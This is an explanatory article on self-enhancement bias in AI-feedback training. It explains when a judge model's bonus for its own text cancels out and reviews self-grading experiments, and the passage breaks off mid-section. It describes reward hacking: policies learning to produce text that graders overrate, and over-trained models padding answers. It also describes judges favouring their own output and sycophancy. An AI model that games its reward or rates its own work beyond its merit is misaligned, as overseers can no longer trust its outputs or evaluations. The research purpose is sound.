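# Self-enhancement bias in training on AI feedback, and why comparing responses from a single model changes the problem

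## How AI feedback trains a model, and what self-enhancement bias is

During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, using a very large body of writing. Developers then train it to be an assistant, and much of this later training relies on judgements about which of two answers to the same request is better. At first people supplied these judgements, in a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In AI feedback, a language model called the judge scores or compares the answers instead, and its judgements become the training signal.

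Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic named the procedure reinforcement learning from AI feedback in *Constitutional AI*, where they trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without any human labels for harm. The procedure has since become routine. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of one human preference at a dollar or more and that of a model's at under a cent. He also offers a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels have little noise and a lot of bias. Averaging over many labels reduces noise but not bias, because bias pushes every label in the same direction.

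One such bias is self-enhancement bias, the tendency of judge models to rate their own text too highly. How much it matters in training depends on which models wrote the responses the judge compares.

### One prompt through the pipeline

Bai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The policy, which is the model being trained, writes two responses to this request. They differ because the policy draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to its own probabilities. Suppose response A names an app that will hack the wifi, and response B declines because doing so would invade the neighbour's privacy.

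In the Anthropic experiments, the judge received the conversation, two responses marked A and B, and one written principle drawn at random from a set of sixteen. One of the sixteen asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge then completed the phrase "The answer is:", and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each letter. If it gives 20% to A and 80% to B, those two numbers are the label. The prompt, the chosen response B and the rejected response A form a preference pair.

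A judge can also grade responses one at a time. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) note that single grades scale better than pairwise comparisons, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors. They add that single grades can miss small differences and are likely to shift more when the judge model changes. A developer can use a grade directly as a reward, or rank several graded responses to form pairs. Lambert describes a newer variant in which the judge works through a rubric, a checklist for that particular prompt, and training pushes the policy towards whichever of its own answers satisfies the rubric best.

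Many pipelines then fit a reward model to the labels. This is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, and it can score any new response without another call to the judge. Bai and colleagues fitted theirs to a mix of 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human-labelled comparisons about helpfulness. They then used nearly a million additional prompts for reinforcement learning.

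The standard link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = sigmoid(s1 − s2), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here s1 and s2 are the scores of responses y1 and y2. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. For the wifi pair, the judge's 80% corresponds to a gap of about 1.39 in favour of B.

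The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so scores of 6.39 and 5 reproduce the label exactly as well as 1.39 and 0 do. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give the general result in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book. Comparisons can establish how much better one response is than another, but they cannot determine the absolute level of the scores.

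The last step is to update the policy. The policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, over thousands of batches or more. Some methods skip the separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy directly on the preference pairs.

### The penalty for drifting, and perplexity

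A reward model only approximates quality, so a policy trained hard enough against it will learn to produce text that scores well for reasons other than quality. Bai and colleagues found that their over-trained models became too harsh, or padded answers to hostile prompts with stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy then maximises

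average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently two models spread their probability over possible responses. Developers estimate it by sampling responses from the policy, subtracting the starting model's log-probability for each response from the policy's, and averaging the results. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

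Lambert derives the policy that would solve this problem exactly. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. Real training only approximates this policy, but the formula shows roughly how much an error in the reward can matter. Suppose the reward model overrates one response by 0.5 relative to another. That error multiplies the odds of the overrated response against the other by about 2.7 at β = 0.5, and by about 148 at β = 0.1. A stronger penalty, meaning a larger β, therefore limits the effect of errors, but it limits the effect of deserved rewards just as much, because both enter the formula in the same way.

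Log-probabilities also measure how expected a text is to a model. The probability a model gives a whole text is the product of the probabilities it gives each token in turn. Perplexity converts this into a per-token figure, defined as e raised to the average negative log-probability. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. Low perplexity means the text has high familiarity, that is, it is much like what the model would have produced. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model, but text from another source can too if it is plain or conventional enough, so authorship and familiarity need separate names.

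### Who writes, who judges, who learns

Training on AI feedback involves writing responses, judging them, and learning from the judgments. One model can do all three jobs, or a different model can do each.

In the Anthropic experiments, one fine-tuned model wrote both responses and was also the starting point for reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues did this so that the reward model would learn from the sort of text it would later score, at least early in training. Any pipeline that follows the same reasoning will produce same-model comparisons, in which one model wrote all the responses. Mixed-model comparisons instead use responses from different models.

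The judge and the policy were different but related models. Bai and colleagues call the judge "independent", but a few lines earlier they write that the labels come from "the language model itself", and both descriptions are partly right. For most labels, the judge was a pretrained model with no assistant training, and the policy had begun as a pretrained model from the same series. In a further experiment, the researchers used an assistant trained to be helpful as the judge and had it reason step by step before choosing. An assistant of that kind had also written the revised answers used to fine-tune the policy. So even in this founding example, the judge was reading text somewhat like its own.

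Lambert discusses whether one model should both write and judge responses. Several groups have released models built only for judging, but these are not widely used in documented training recipes. He thinks leading models are already trained extensively to judge, so developers rarely need a dedicated judge unless their work depends on private information. If developers follow that advice, the same model will often do both jobs.

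### What counts as self-enhancement bias

Self-enhancement bias occurs when a judge rates its own text higher than the text's quality warrants. Many papers, including *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), call it self-preference bias. The definition has to mention quality because a strong model often does write the better answer, and it judges correctly when it picks that answer.

An example from *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of twelve biases in judge models, illustrates the distinction. A judge compares its own answer, which states that 3.11 is larger than 3.8, with another that correctly states the reverse. If the judge prefers its own answer, it is biased, or at least wrong. If it had written the correct answer instead, the same preference for its own text would be justified.

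Measuring the bias therefore requires an outside standard of quality, such as a known correct answer or a panel of people, as well as a count of how often the judge picks its own answers. The bias is the amount by which the judge favors its own answers beyond what that standard supports. If people prefer a model's answers in 60% of comparisons and the model as judge prefers them in 70%, only the extra ten points may be bias.

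The name "self-enhancement bias" comes from Zheng and colleagues, who took it from research on social cognition. They studied the first generation of chat assistants, and their figures are now of historical interest. They asked six models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1 and three smaller open models) 80 two-part questions and collected about 3,000 votes on their answers from 58 expert labellers, mostly graduate students. Then they asked language models to judge the same answers and compared each model's win rate under the different judges.

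GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than the human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The judges that did favour themselves also favoured some other models, so they may have preferred a certain style of answer rather than their own answers as such.

Zheng and colleagues wrote that their study "cannot determine" whether the models have the bias, because they had little data and the differences were small. A controlled test would rewrite an answer in another model's style and check whether the verdict changes, but they explained that this is difficult because rewriting an answer tends to change its quality. Later papers often cite the 10% and 25% figures without mentioning this uncertainty.

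The human votes were an imperfect standard too. Excluding ties, two experts agreed with each other on 81% of votes, while GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85%. When experts who had disagreed with GPT-4 saw its verdict, they found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of the excess that looks like favouritism may therefore reflect merit that the voters missed, although people might also be persuaded by a model's explanation because it is fluent.

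Later work has kept the term and mostly found the effect. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) re-examines the votes that Zheng and colleagues released and describes a slight bias of GPT-4 towards its own answers. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports the same tendency in judges that handle images as well as text.

Judges also have biases that don't depend on who wrote an answer or how good it is. Position bias is a preference for answers in a certain place in the prompt, and a developer can largely correct for it by asking the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time. Length bias is usually a preference for longer answers regardless of quality, although *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the direction varies by model family, with Claude tending to prefer shorter ones.

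Self-enhancement bias clearly distorts a ranking of rival models, because the judge's own model ranks higher than it should. Its effect on training is less clear, because the policy receives only scores or preferences, often between two of its own responses, and no information about who wrote each response. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) dismisses the bias as no issue in debates where one model argues both sides, and a similar argument could be made about training. That leaves open what a model learns when it is trained by a judge that favours itself.

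## Why the bias can cancel when one model wrote both responses

The argument that self-enhancement bias does little harm in training seems to have first appeared in print in October 2023, as a single sentence in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) review the known biases of judge models before turning to their main subject, the preference for long answers. They write that self-enhancement bias is a problem when judges benchmark rival models, but they think it matters much less in training on AI feedback, since "the comparisons are always between answers generated by the same model". They give no derivation or test of this claim.

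Preference datasets don't always compare responses from a single model. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*, describe UltraFeedback, a training dataset in which GPT-4 rated responses from four different models to about 64,000 prompts. A judge's favouritism towards one model can easily distort such data. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, point out that ready-made preference datasets often contain responses from a model other than the policy. The bias can still cancel in those datasets, as long as one model wrote both responses in each pair.

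So the claim is a conditional one, and it follows from the Bradley-Terry formula in a few lines.

### The subtraction

Suppose that a judge's score for a text has two parts:

s = q + b × (1 if the judge wrote the text, 0 if it did not)

The judge's score s for a response is the quality of the text, q, plus a fixed authorship bonus, b, if the judge wrote it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance that the judge prefers response 1 depends only on s1 − s2. If the judge wrote both responses, this gap is (q1 + b) − (q2 + b), which equals q1 − q2. If the judge wrote neither, the gap is also q1 − q2. The bonus affects the verdict only when the judge wrote exactly one of the two.

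As an illustration with invented numbers, take a response that is better than its rival by 0.5 and a judge whose authorship bonus is 0.8:

| Who wrote the responses | Score gap | How often the better response wins |
|---|---|---|
| The judge wrote both | 0.5 | 62% |
| The judge wrote neither | 0.5 | 62% |
| The judge wrote only the better one | 1.3 | 79% |
| The judge wrote only the weaker one | −0.3 | 43% |

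The 0.8 bonus is large enough to make the judge usually prefer the weaker response when it wrote only that one, so most labels in such a dataset would train the policy toward worse responses. If the judge wrote both responses, its labels are exactly as good as those of a judge with no bonus, whether the bonus is 0.8 or 8.

A more general version of this result appears in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the training method of that name. The paper calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Equivalent reward functions produce the same preferences and, when training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the same best policy. The bonus can therefore vary from prompt to prompt. A judge could add 3 points to all of its own poems and nothing to its own arithmetic, and the extra points would still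 cancel, because every comparison is between responses to the same prompt.

In the formula for the best policy, a bonus of 0.8 for every response at β = 0.1 multiplies each response's e^(reward/β) by e^8, or about 2,981. The rescaling then divides them all by that same amount, so the bonus cancels.

### A judge inside the training loop

Online AI feedback, a method from Guo and colleagues, comes close to the situation the argument assumes. At each training step, the policy writes two responses to a prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the policy learns from that pair immediately. The updated policy writes the next pair, so both responses in a pair always come from the same model.

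The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the researchers average its scores to remove position bias. The update then uses DPO or a similar method. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, writes out the DPO version of the loss, which training tries to make small:

loss = −log sigmoid(β × (change for the chosen response − change for the rejected response))

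The "change" for a response is its log-probability under the current policy minus its log-probability under the starting model. The judge affects this formula only by deciding which response counts as chosen. An authorship bonus could therefore do harm only by changing that decision, which it cannot do when both responses receive the same bonus.

Guo and colleagues trained the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 model to summarise forum posts and to be helpful and harmless in conversation, using the largest version as judge. Human raters compared the results with those of ordinary DPO, which trains on a fixed set of human preferences. For summaries, the raters preferred online DPO in 64% of cases and ordinary DPO in 8%, and called the rest ties. The figures were 59% and 20% for helpfulness, and 60% and 4% for harmlessness.

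In these main experiments the judge had written neither response, so it could not favour its own writing. A further experiment came closer to self-judgement by repeating the summary training with smaller judges, including one the same size as the policy. With that judge, the policy still beat its starting point in 82% of comparisons, against 95% with the largest judge. Human raters gave its summaries an average of 3.41 out of 5, about the same as the 3.38 they gave to a policy trained by RLHF.

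The experiment shows that a judge of the same family and size can supply a useful signal. It does not isolate the authorship bonus, because the larger judges were also better judges, and the researchers did not measure how much any of them favoured its own text.

Lee and colleagues started with the same model as both judge and author. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, both to answer requests and to pick the better of two responses. They then trained one copy as the policy and kept a second copy frozen as the judge. At the first step, the judge compares responses it could have generated itself. As training moves the policy away from the judge, any authorship bonus may shrink. If it shrinks equally for both responses in a pair, the subtraction still removes it.

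### What a reward model can learn from these pairs

Many developers put a reward model between the judge and the policy. If its labels come only from same-model comparisons, the reward model cannot learn a fixed authorship bonus from the judge and pass it on to the policy.

If one model wrote both responses in each of 1,000 pairs, and the better response leads by 0.5, a judge will pick the better response about 620 times, whether its authorship bonus is 0, 0.8 or 8. Judges with these three bonuses produce the same labels, apart from random variation, so no method of fitting a reward model can distinguish between them. To estimate the bonus, b, a developer would need some pairs in which the judge wrote one response and another model wrote the other. Mixed-model data contain such pairs, so a reward model fitted to them can learn the bonus.

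Comparisons don't determine the overall level of a reward model's scores. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) had to deal with this because it combines several reward models by taking the lowest or the middle score, which is meaningless if each model's scores are at a different level. The researchers therefore added a small penalty during fitting that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

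For the wifi pair, with its gap of about 1.39, a very small penalty of this kind would bring the two scores close to +0.69 and −0.69. The penalty determines their level, and the judge's bonus still doesn't affect it.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, cautions that the data used to fit a reward model do not fully determine how it scores responses outside those data. If the data contain only one model's responses, the reward model may overrate or underrate other models' responses for reasons unrelated to the judge. A developer who trains only the model that wrote the original responses may not encounter this problem early on, but one who uses the same reward model to rank several models could.

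### Scoring responses one at a time

The bonuses also cancel when a developer uses the judge's grades directly as rewards instead of comparing responses in pairs, but for a different reason.

The standard training algorithms are policy-gradient methods. For each sampled response, they adjust the model in the direction that makes the response more probable, by an amount proportional to its reward. If every reward contains the same extra amount c, the average extra adjustment is

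c × sum over responses of [probability × gradient of log-probability]

The gradient is the direction, in the space of the model's parameters, in which a quantity rises fastest. A response's probability times the gradient of its log-probability equals the gradient of its probability, so summing over all responses gives the gradient of their total probability. That total is always 1, so its gradient is zero. A bonus shared by every response therefore has no effect on average.

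Suppose, for example, that a policy has only two possible responses, A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and a single parameter, the log-odds of A against B. Each sample of A pushes the parameter up by 0.3 times its reward, and each sample of B pushes it down by 0.7 times its reward. A bonus of 0.8 on both rewards adds an average upward push of 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.168 and an average downward push of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.168. These cancel because the policy samples A more often, but each sample of B has a proportionally larger effect.

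Real batches are rarely perfectly balanced. If ten samples include eight As and two Bs, the bonus adds a net push of 0.8 towards A. Other batches will push the other way, so over many batches the bonus adds noise but not bias.

Developers can remove this noise as well. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples several responses to the same prompt and subtracts their average reward from each response's reward. Rewards of 5, 6, 8 and 9 become −2, −1, +1 and +2. Adding 0.8 to all four rewards also raises the average by 0.8, so the differences stay the same. GRPO then divides the differences by the group's standard deviation, which a shared bonus doesn't change either. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), which uses GRPO to train models that write reasoning for another model to follow, includes a short proof that any constant added to the rewards of all responses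 to a prompt cancels out.

The same step also discards information a developer may want. A group of mostly good responses and a group of mostly bad ones can produce similar updates if the scores within each group are spread out in the same way. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists this among the algorithm's distortions.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, learned to write plans for experiments in alignment research. In one baseline, Haiku 4.5 also graded the plans, and GRPO turned its grades into updates. If Haiku simply added half a point to every plan it recognised as its own, the half point would not change the training.

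### When the bonus differs between the two responses

The bias cancels only if the judge gives both responses the same bonus. In the earlier example, one response is better by 0.5. If the judge wrote both responses but adds 0.8 to the weaker one and only 0.2 to the better one, the gap becomes −0.1, and the better response wins just under half the time.

A bonus for authorship alone can't make a judge prefer one response over the other, because both have the same author. But a judge might favour its own text because of some property that the text usually has, such as a familiar choice of words. One response can have more of this property than the other, so this kind of favouritism can still affect the comparison.

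Saito and colleagues document a bias with this structure in the same paper. They had a small open model, Vicuna-7B, write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, including one for a travel blog about Hawaii. GPT-4 then compared pairs of these answers. It tended to choose the longer one, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. Vicuna wrote every answer, so having a single model write both responses did not remove the preference for length.

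They admit that the longer answers may have been better, so they also compared GPT-4's choices with people's on a set of recorded conversations. GPT-4 disagreed with people 33 percentage points more often when people had preferred the shorter response than when they had preferred the longer one. For the older GPT-3.5, the gap was 43 points.

Guo and colleagues show how readily the policy learns such a preference from the judge. When they told the judge to prefer responses that were "helpful and very short", the average response fell from about 120 tokens to about 40. Human ratings for helpfulness also fell, from 4.08 to 3.26, only slightly above the starting model's 3.19. The researchers chose this preference deliberately and could see its effect, but the policy would learn an unintended one in the same way.

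Subtracting one response's score from another's removes an authorship bonus, provided that both scores contain it. Some papers say that judge bias doesn't cancel, but they are referring to averaging, which leaves bias in place however much feedback there is. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) does this, using the example of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Subtraction wouldn't remove a judge's preference for flattery either, because one response can flatter more than the other.

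### When the scale runs out

A judge that grades on a fixed scale may be unable to add its full bonus to a high-scoring response. Suppose a judge adds 1.5 points to its own text, and it wrote two responses that deserve 8 and 9.5 out of 10. The first receives 9.5. The second would receive 11, but the scale stops at 10. The gap shrinks from 1.5 to 0.5, and under the Bradley-Terry formula the chance of preferring the better response falls from 82% to 62%. If the responses deserved 8.6 and 9.5, both would receive 10.

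Grading in whole numbers can have a similar effect in the middle of the scale. Scores of 7.1 and 7.6 round to 7 and 8. With a bonus of 0.8 they become 7.9 and 8.4, and both round to 8.

Here, the judge's bonus for its own text makes it worse at telling good responses from very good ones, most of all for policies that already write well. The bonus doesn't favour one model over another, because the judge's text isn't being compared with another model's.

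GRPO's division by the standard deviation repairs some of the damage but introduces another distortion. Take three responses that deserve 6, 8 and 9.5, again with a bonus of 1.5 and a ceiling of 10. The judge gives them 7.5, 9.5 and 10. After GRPO's adjustments, the middle and best responses receive 0.46 and 0.93, instead of the 0.12 and 1.16 they would receive without the ceiling. The policy still learns to avoid the worst response, but GRPO now reinforces the middle one much more than it should.

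Division can't help when all the scores are equal. *Correct Is Not Enough* works through this case for a reward that combines a judge's grade for a piece of reasoning with a test of whether the reasoning helped another model reach the right answer. If the judge gives every piece of reasoning the same grade, the ranking depends on the test alone. If the judge's grade were the only reward, the policy would learn nothing from a group with equal grades.

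Ceilings matter more as developers move from having the judge choose between responses to having it score them. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) replaced the judge's choice in Guo and colleagues' method with a score, arguing that a choice discards detail. They report that scores agreed with human judgement more often than choices did, and that the resulting policies did better according to GPT-4-Turbo and on MT-Bench. The change is reasonable, but it exposes training to problems with the rating scale that a choice between two responses avoids.

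### When a fixed bar decides

Many pipelines use a rule such as "keep every response that scores above 8, and train on those". An authorship bonus does not cancel under such a rule, because it raises the judge's score but not the threshold.

Suppose three responses to a prompt deserve scores of 6.9, 7.5 and 8.3, and the policy trains only on responses that meet a threshold of 8. A fair judge would pass only the third. A judge that adds a bonus of 0.8 scores them 7.7, 8.3 and 9.1, so it also passes the second, which falls short of the intended standard. The bonus has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 7.2. Keeping only the best response to each prompt would avoid the problem, because the bonus doesn't change the order of the responses.

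Even without self-enhancement bias, a fixed threshold is questionable if the scores come from a reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) stresses that a single score from a Bradley-Terry reward model can't be read as the probability that a response is correct. A developer who wants to use a score threshold, for example to block unsafe responses, first has to calibrate the scores against known cases.

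Some developers give a response a reward of 1 if it clears the bar and 0 if it doesn't. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) shows that with such rewards, the strength of GRPO's learning signal is proportional to the square root of p × (1 − p), where p is the fraction of responses that pass. The signal is strongest when half the responses pass and fades as the pass rate approaches 0 or 1.

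An authorship bonus can therefore strengthen or weaken the signal. If it raises the pass rate on an easy prompt from 50% to 90%, the signal weakens by 40% and does less to improve the policy. If it raises the pass rate on a hard prompt from 5% to 50%, the signal more than doubles, but much of it now rewards responses that should have failed.

A fixed reference answer can serve as the bar. In *Online Self-Preferring Language Models*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a frozen copy of the initial policy to compare each new response with a blank answer. They rank the responses by how strongly this judge prefers them to the blank, then pair the highest with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. The judge did not write the blank, so any authorship bonus raises all these preferences, but it doesn't change their order, and the pairing depends only on the order. To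 produce the training labels, the judge compares the two responses in each pair directly, so the bonus cancels as before.

Using the preference over a blank answer as the reward would be riskier. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier method that did this, and object that a model's stated probabilities don't reliably measure confidence until they are calibrated. A bonus would add to the problem. If two responses beat the blank by 2 and 2.5, the Bradley-Terry formula gives them rewards of 88.1% and 92.4%. A bonus of 0.8 raises the rewards to 94.3% and 96.4%, halving the difference between them.

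## Training runs in which a model was graded by itself

If an authorship bonus cancels, a policy should be able to learn from a judge that favours its own writing, even when the judge is a copy of the policy. Several groups have trained models this way. Their results test an assumption behind the algebra, that a model can tell its better answers from its worse ones well enough to learn from its own grades.

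### Google's comparison of AI and human feedback

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained versions of PaLM 2, a family of Google models from 2023, on AI feedback and on human feedback. (This is a different group from the Lee and colleagues who used a frozen copy of Llama-2-7B as judge.) The models are now obsolete, but the study is still useful because people judged the outcome, whereas the later experiments described below relied on another language model for that.

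Every policy started from PaLM 2 XS, the extra-small version. The baseline for summarizing Reddit posts was PaLM 2 XS fine-tuned on example summaries, and the baseline for helpful and harmless conversation was a variant trained to follow instructions. In the main experiments, the judge was PaLM 2 L, the large version, and its labels were used to train a reward model the same size as the policy. The human-feedback policies were trained the same way, but with human labels.

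The researchers then showed people responses from several policies to the same prompt and asked for a ranking without ties. They collected about 2,000 such sets and had three people rate each one. The trained policies beat the baseline at these rates:

| Training signal | Summaries | Helpful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback, large judge | 71% | 63% |
| AI feedback, judge of the policy's size | 68% | not reported |
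| Direct scoring by a judge of the policy's size | 74% | 66% |

When raters compared the human-feedback and AI-feedback policies directly, they had no clear preference on either task. On harmlessness, they rated 88% of the AI-feedback policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback policy and 64% for the baseline.

Some of the advantage in summaries came from length. The AI-feedback summaries averaged 164 characters and the baseline's 132, and people tend to prefer longer ones. The researchers estimated that at equal length the win rates would fall from 71% to 59%, from 68% to 59% and from 74% to 65%. All three policies would still beat the baseline, but by much less. The researchers published no such correction for the 66% win rate in helpful conversation.

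### Whose text the judge was reading

To fit their reward models, Lee and colleagues took existing datasets of human preferences and replaced the human labels with PaLM 2's. The summaries came from a set of 92,000 comparisons that OpenAI had released, and the conversations came from Anthropic. PaLM 2 had written none of these responses, so the 68% is not a result about self-grading, even though the judge and policy were the same size and closely related.

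The two summaries in a pair often came from different policies, so many of these were mixed-model comparisons. But the judge had written neither summary, so its labels contained no authorship bonus for the reward model to learn. During training, only the reward model scored the policy's text. The 71% and 68% figures are therefore not evidence for or against self-enhancement bias.

The results give some evidence of how good a judge has to be. On summaries, PaLM 2 L agreed with human preferences 78.0% of the time, PaLM 2 S 73.8%, and PaLM 2 XS only 62.7%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers measured this on pairs where the human labellers had been confident, presumably the easier ones.

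PaLM 2 XS also had a severe position bias. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, it chose the same position in 56% of cases, nearly always the second. Averaging the two orders turns many of those contradictory verdicts into near-ties, which give the reward model little useful or misleading signal.

A policy trained on these poor labels still beat the baseline in 68% of comparisons, against 71% with the large judge, a difference that was not statistically significant. A judge that is often wrong can still be useful, as long as its errors don't all bias the policy in the same direction.

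Agreement with people was an unreliable predictor of training results in another experiment too. The researchers compared two prompts for the large judge. The reward model fitted to one prompt's labels agreed with people on 77.9% of held-out pairs, and the reward model fitted to the other's agreed on 74.2%. After training, raters preferred the policy from the less accurate reward model 59% of the time. So if self-enhancement bias lowers a judge's accuracy by a few points, one can't infer from that drop how much worse the trained policy will be.

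### Direct scoring

Only one of the paper's methods, direct-RLAIF, had the judge grade the policy's own text. This method uses no reward model. Each time the policy writes a response during training, the judge is prompted to score it from 1 to 10, and the score becomes the reward.

The researchers averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it, instead of taking the most likely score. If the judge gives 20% to a score of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the average is 7.1. This avoids the precision lost by rounding to whole numbers, although the score still cannot exceed 10. They then rescaled the average to a range from −1 to 1.

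For summaries, the judge was the instruction-following PaLM 2 XS and the policy began as the PaLM 2 XS fine-tuned on Reddit summaries, so they were different versions of the same model. For helpful conversation, the policy started from the same checkpoint, or saved set of parameters, as the judge. At the first step of training, the judge was therefore grading text that it would have been equally likely to write itself.

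That policy beat its starting point in 66% of comparisons. In the slides for their conference talk, Lee and colleagues compared this with 63% for the standard method, which used the much larger PaLM 2 L as judge. This result is good evidence that a model can improve by grading itself, because the people who confirmed the improvement had no stake in the model's style.

The comparison for summaries is closer, because direct scoring and the standard method both used PaLM 2 XS as the judge. Raters preferred the direct-scoring policy's summaries 60% of the time, or an estimated 56% at equal length. The researchers suggest two reasons. Direct scoring trains the policy on the judge's own judgments, without a reward model that copies them imperfectly. The judge also does not go "stale", as a reward model does when the policy begins to write text unlike the reward model's training data.

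The policy did better with direct scoring, where any serious harm from a model grading its own text should have appeared. But the switch changed three things at once: the judge scored responses instead of comparing them, read new text instead of old, and read text from a closely related model instead of an unrelated one. The benefits of the first two changes could have masked some harm from the third.

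A fixed bonus would have had no effect here, because the training algorithm subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward, much as GRPO subtracts the group average. A bonus that varied between responses would have affected training. The researchers weighted the reward at 0.95 and the penalty for drifting at 0.05, so in the exact solution a gap in reward multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(19 × gap). If the judge overrated one response by 0.45 points on its ten-point scale, the gap after rescaling would be 0.1, and the odds of that response would rise by a factor of about 6.7. Real training stops well short of the exact solution, but the penalty was still too weak to prevent a consistent bias in the judge's scores from shifting the policy.

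To decide when to stop, the researchers picked four checkpoints that scored well, had an off-the-shelf language model compare each with the baseline, and read about a dozen examples themselves before choosing one. The 66% figure is therefore for a self-graded policy that another model and the researchers had also checked.

### Claude Haiku 4.5 as its own grader

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, the 2026 study in which Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write plans for alignment experiments, shows more clearly how much that outside check matters. Haiku was both the policy and the grader, and the study compares its grades with those of an "expert", played by Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 4.5.

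The researchers collected about 360 real research proposals from two training programmes for alignment researchers and set aside 60 for testing. For each proposal, the policy had to write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, detailed enough for someone to carry out in about a week. Opus critiqued each plan and scored it from 0 to 100. Its instructions defined 50 as the work of a median alignment researcher.

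Training directly on Opus's scores raised the policy's Opus-graded score by 18 points. Training on Haiku's own scores, with the same grading instructions, recovered 39% of that gain, or about 7 points. In a second setting, the open model Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. Training on the expert's scores raised Qwen's score by 39 points, and training on its own scores recovered 8% of that gain, or about 3 points.

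Self-grading helped in both settings, but far less than grading by a stronger model. Even these gains depended on the stronger model, which the researchers used to decide when to stop training. Within a few hundred steps, training on the model's own grades began to lower the scores that the stronger model gave it. The researchers had the stronger model evaluate the policy every 50 to 100 steps, stopped when the score started to fall, and kept the checkpoint from before the decline. A developer with only Haiku's grades would not have seen the decline and could easily have trained past the peak.

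The study measures how well two graders agree by subtracting each grader's average for a prompt from its scores and correlating what is left. This correlation fell as training went on. A self-enhancement bias that adds the same bonus to every response can't have caused the decline, because subtracting the average removes it. Haiku-like graders must therefore have been misjudging some responses relative to others, and the policy was learning to write the ones they overrated.

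The grader's preference for its own style could produce such errors, but so could a lack of skill. The researchers mention incoherence, invented facts and excessive length as common problems behind sudden drops in the expert's score. A grader with no favouritism might also miss these problems.

Their attempts to improve the grader suggest that the problem was its lack of skill. When they gave Haiku a rubric distilled from Opus's critiques, training recovered about 35% of the gain, no better than with the plain instructions. When they fine-tuned the Haiku grader on thousands of Opus's critiques and scores, and refreshed it every 250 steps, training recovered the full gain with about a tenth as many expert gradings as direct training had needed. A grader built from the same model as the policy can evidently supply a very good signal once it has learned to judge well. However, fine-tuning may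 also have changed how much the grader liked its own kind of text, which the study did not measure.

The expert, Opus, is also related to the policy, Haiku. A flat bonus from Opus for all Claude-like writing would not affect the measured gain, since Haiku wrote the plans both before and after training. Shared taste is more worrying, because if both models favor the same things for the same bad reasons, Haiku's grades will look more accurate when judged by Opus than when judged by a human researcher, and the 39% is too generous.

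In the story-writing setting, the expert and the policy came from different developers, and self-grading recovered much less. But Qwen3-8B is also a weaker model and had a different task, so the contrast proves little. The researchers ran each method only once or twice, and they list using a language model in place of a human expert as a limitation.

### Keeping the policy and changing the judge

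A more direct way to look for harm is to train the same policy several times with different judges. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model. The judge checked each response against written criteria, and the method divided the reward among the tokens according to their estimated contribution to the verdict. The judge was a frozen copy of the policy in one run and a larger model in the others, including one from another developer, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

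An outside grader, Qwen3-30B, scored the results on two sets of medical questions (HealthBench and RaR-Medicine) and two sets of research and science questions (ResearchQA and RaR-Science):

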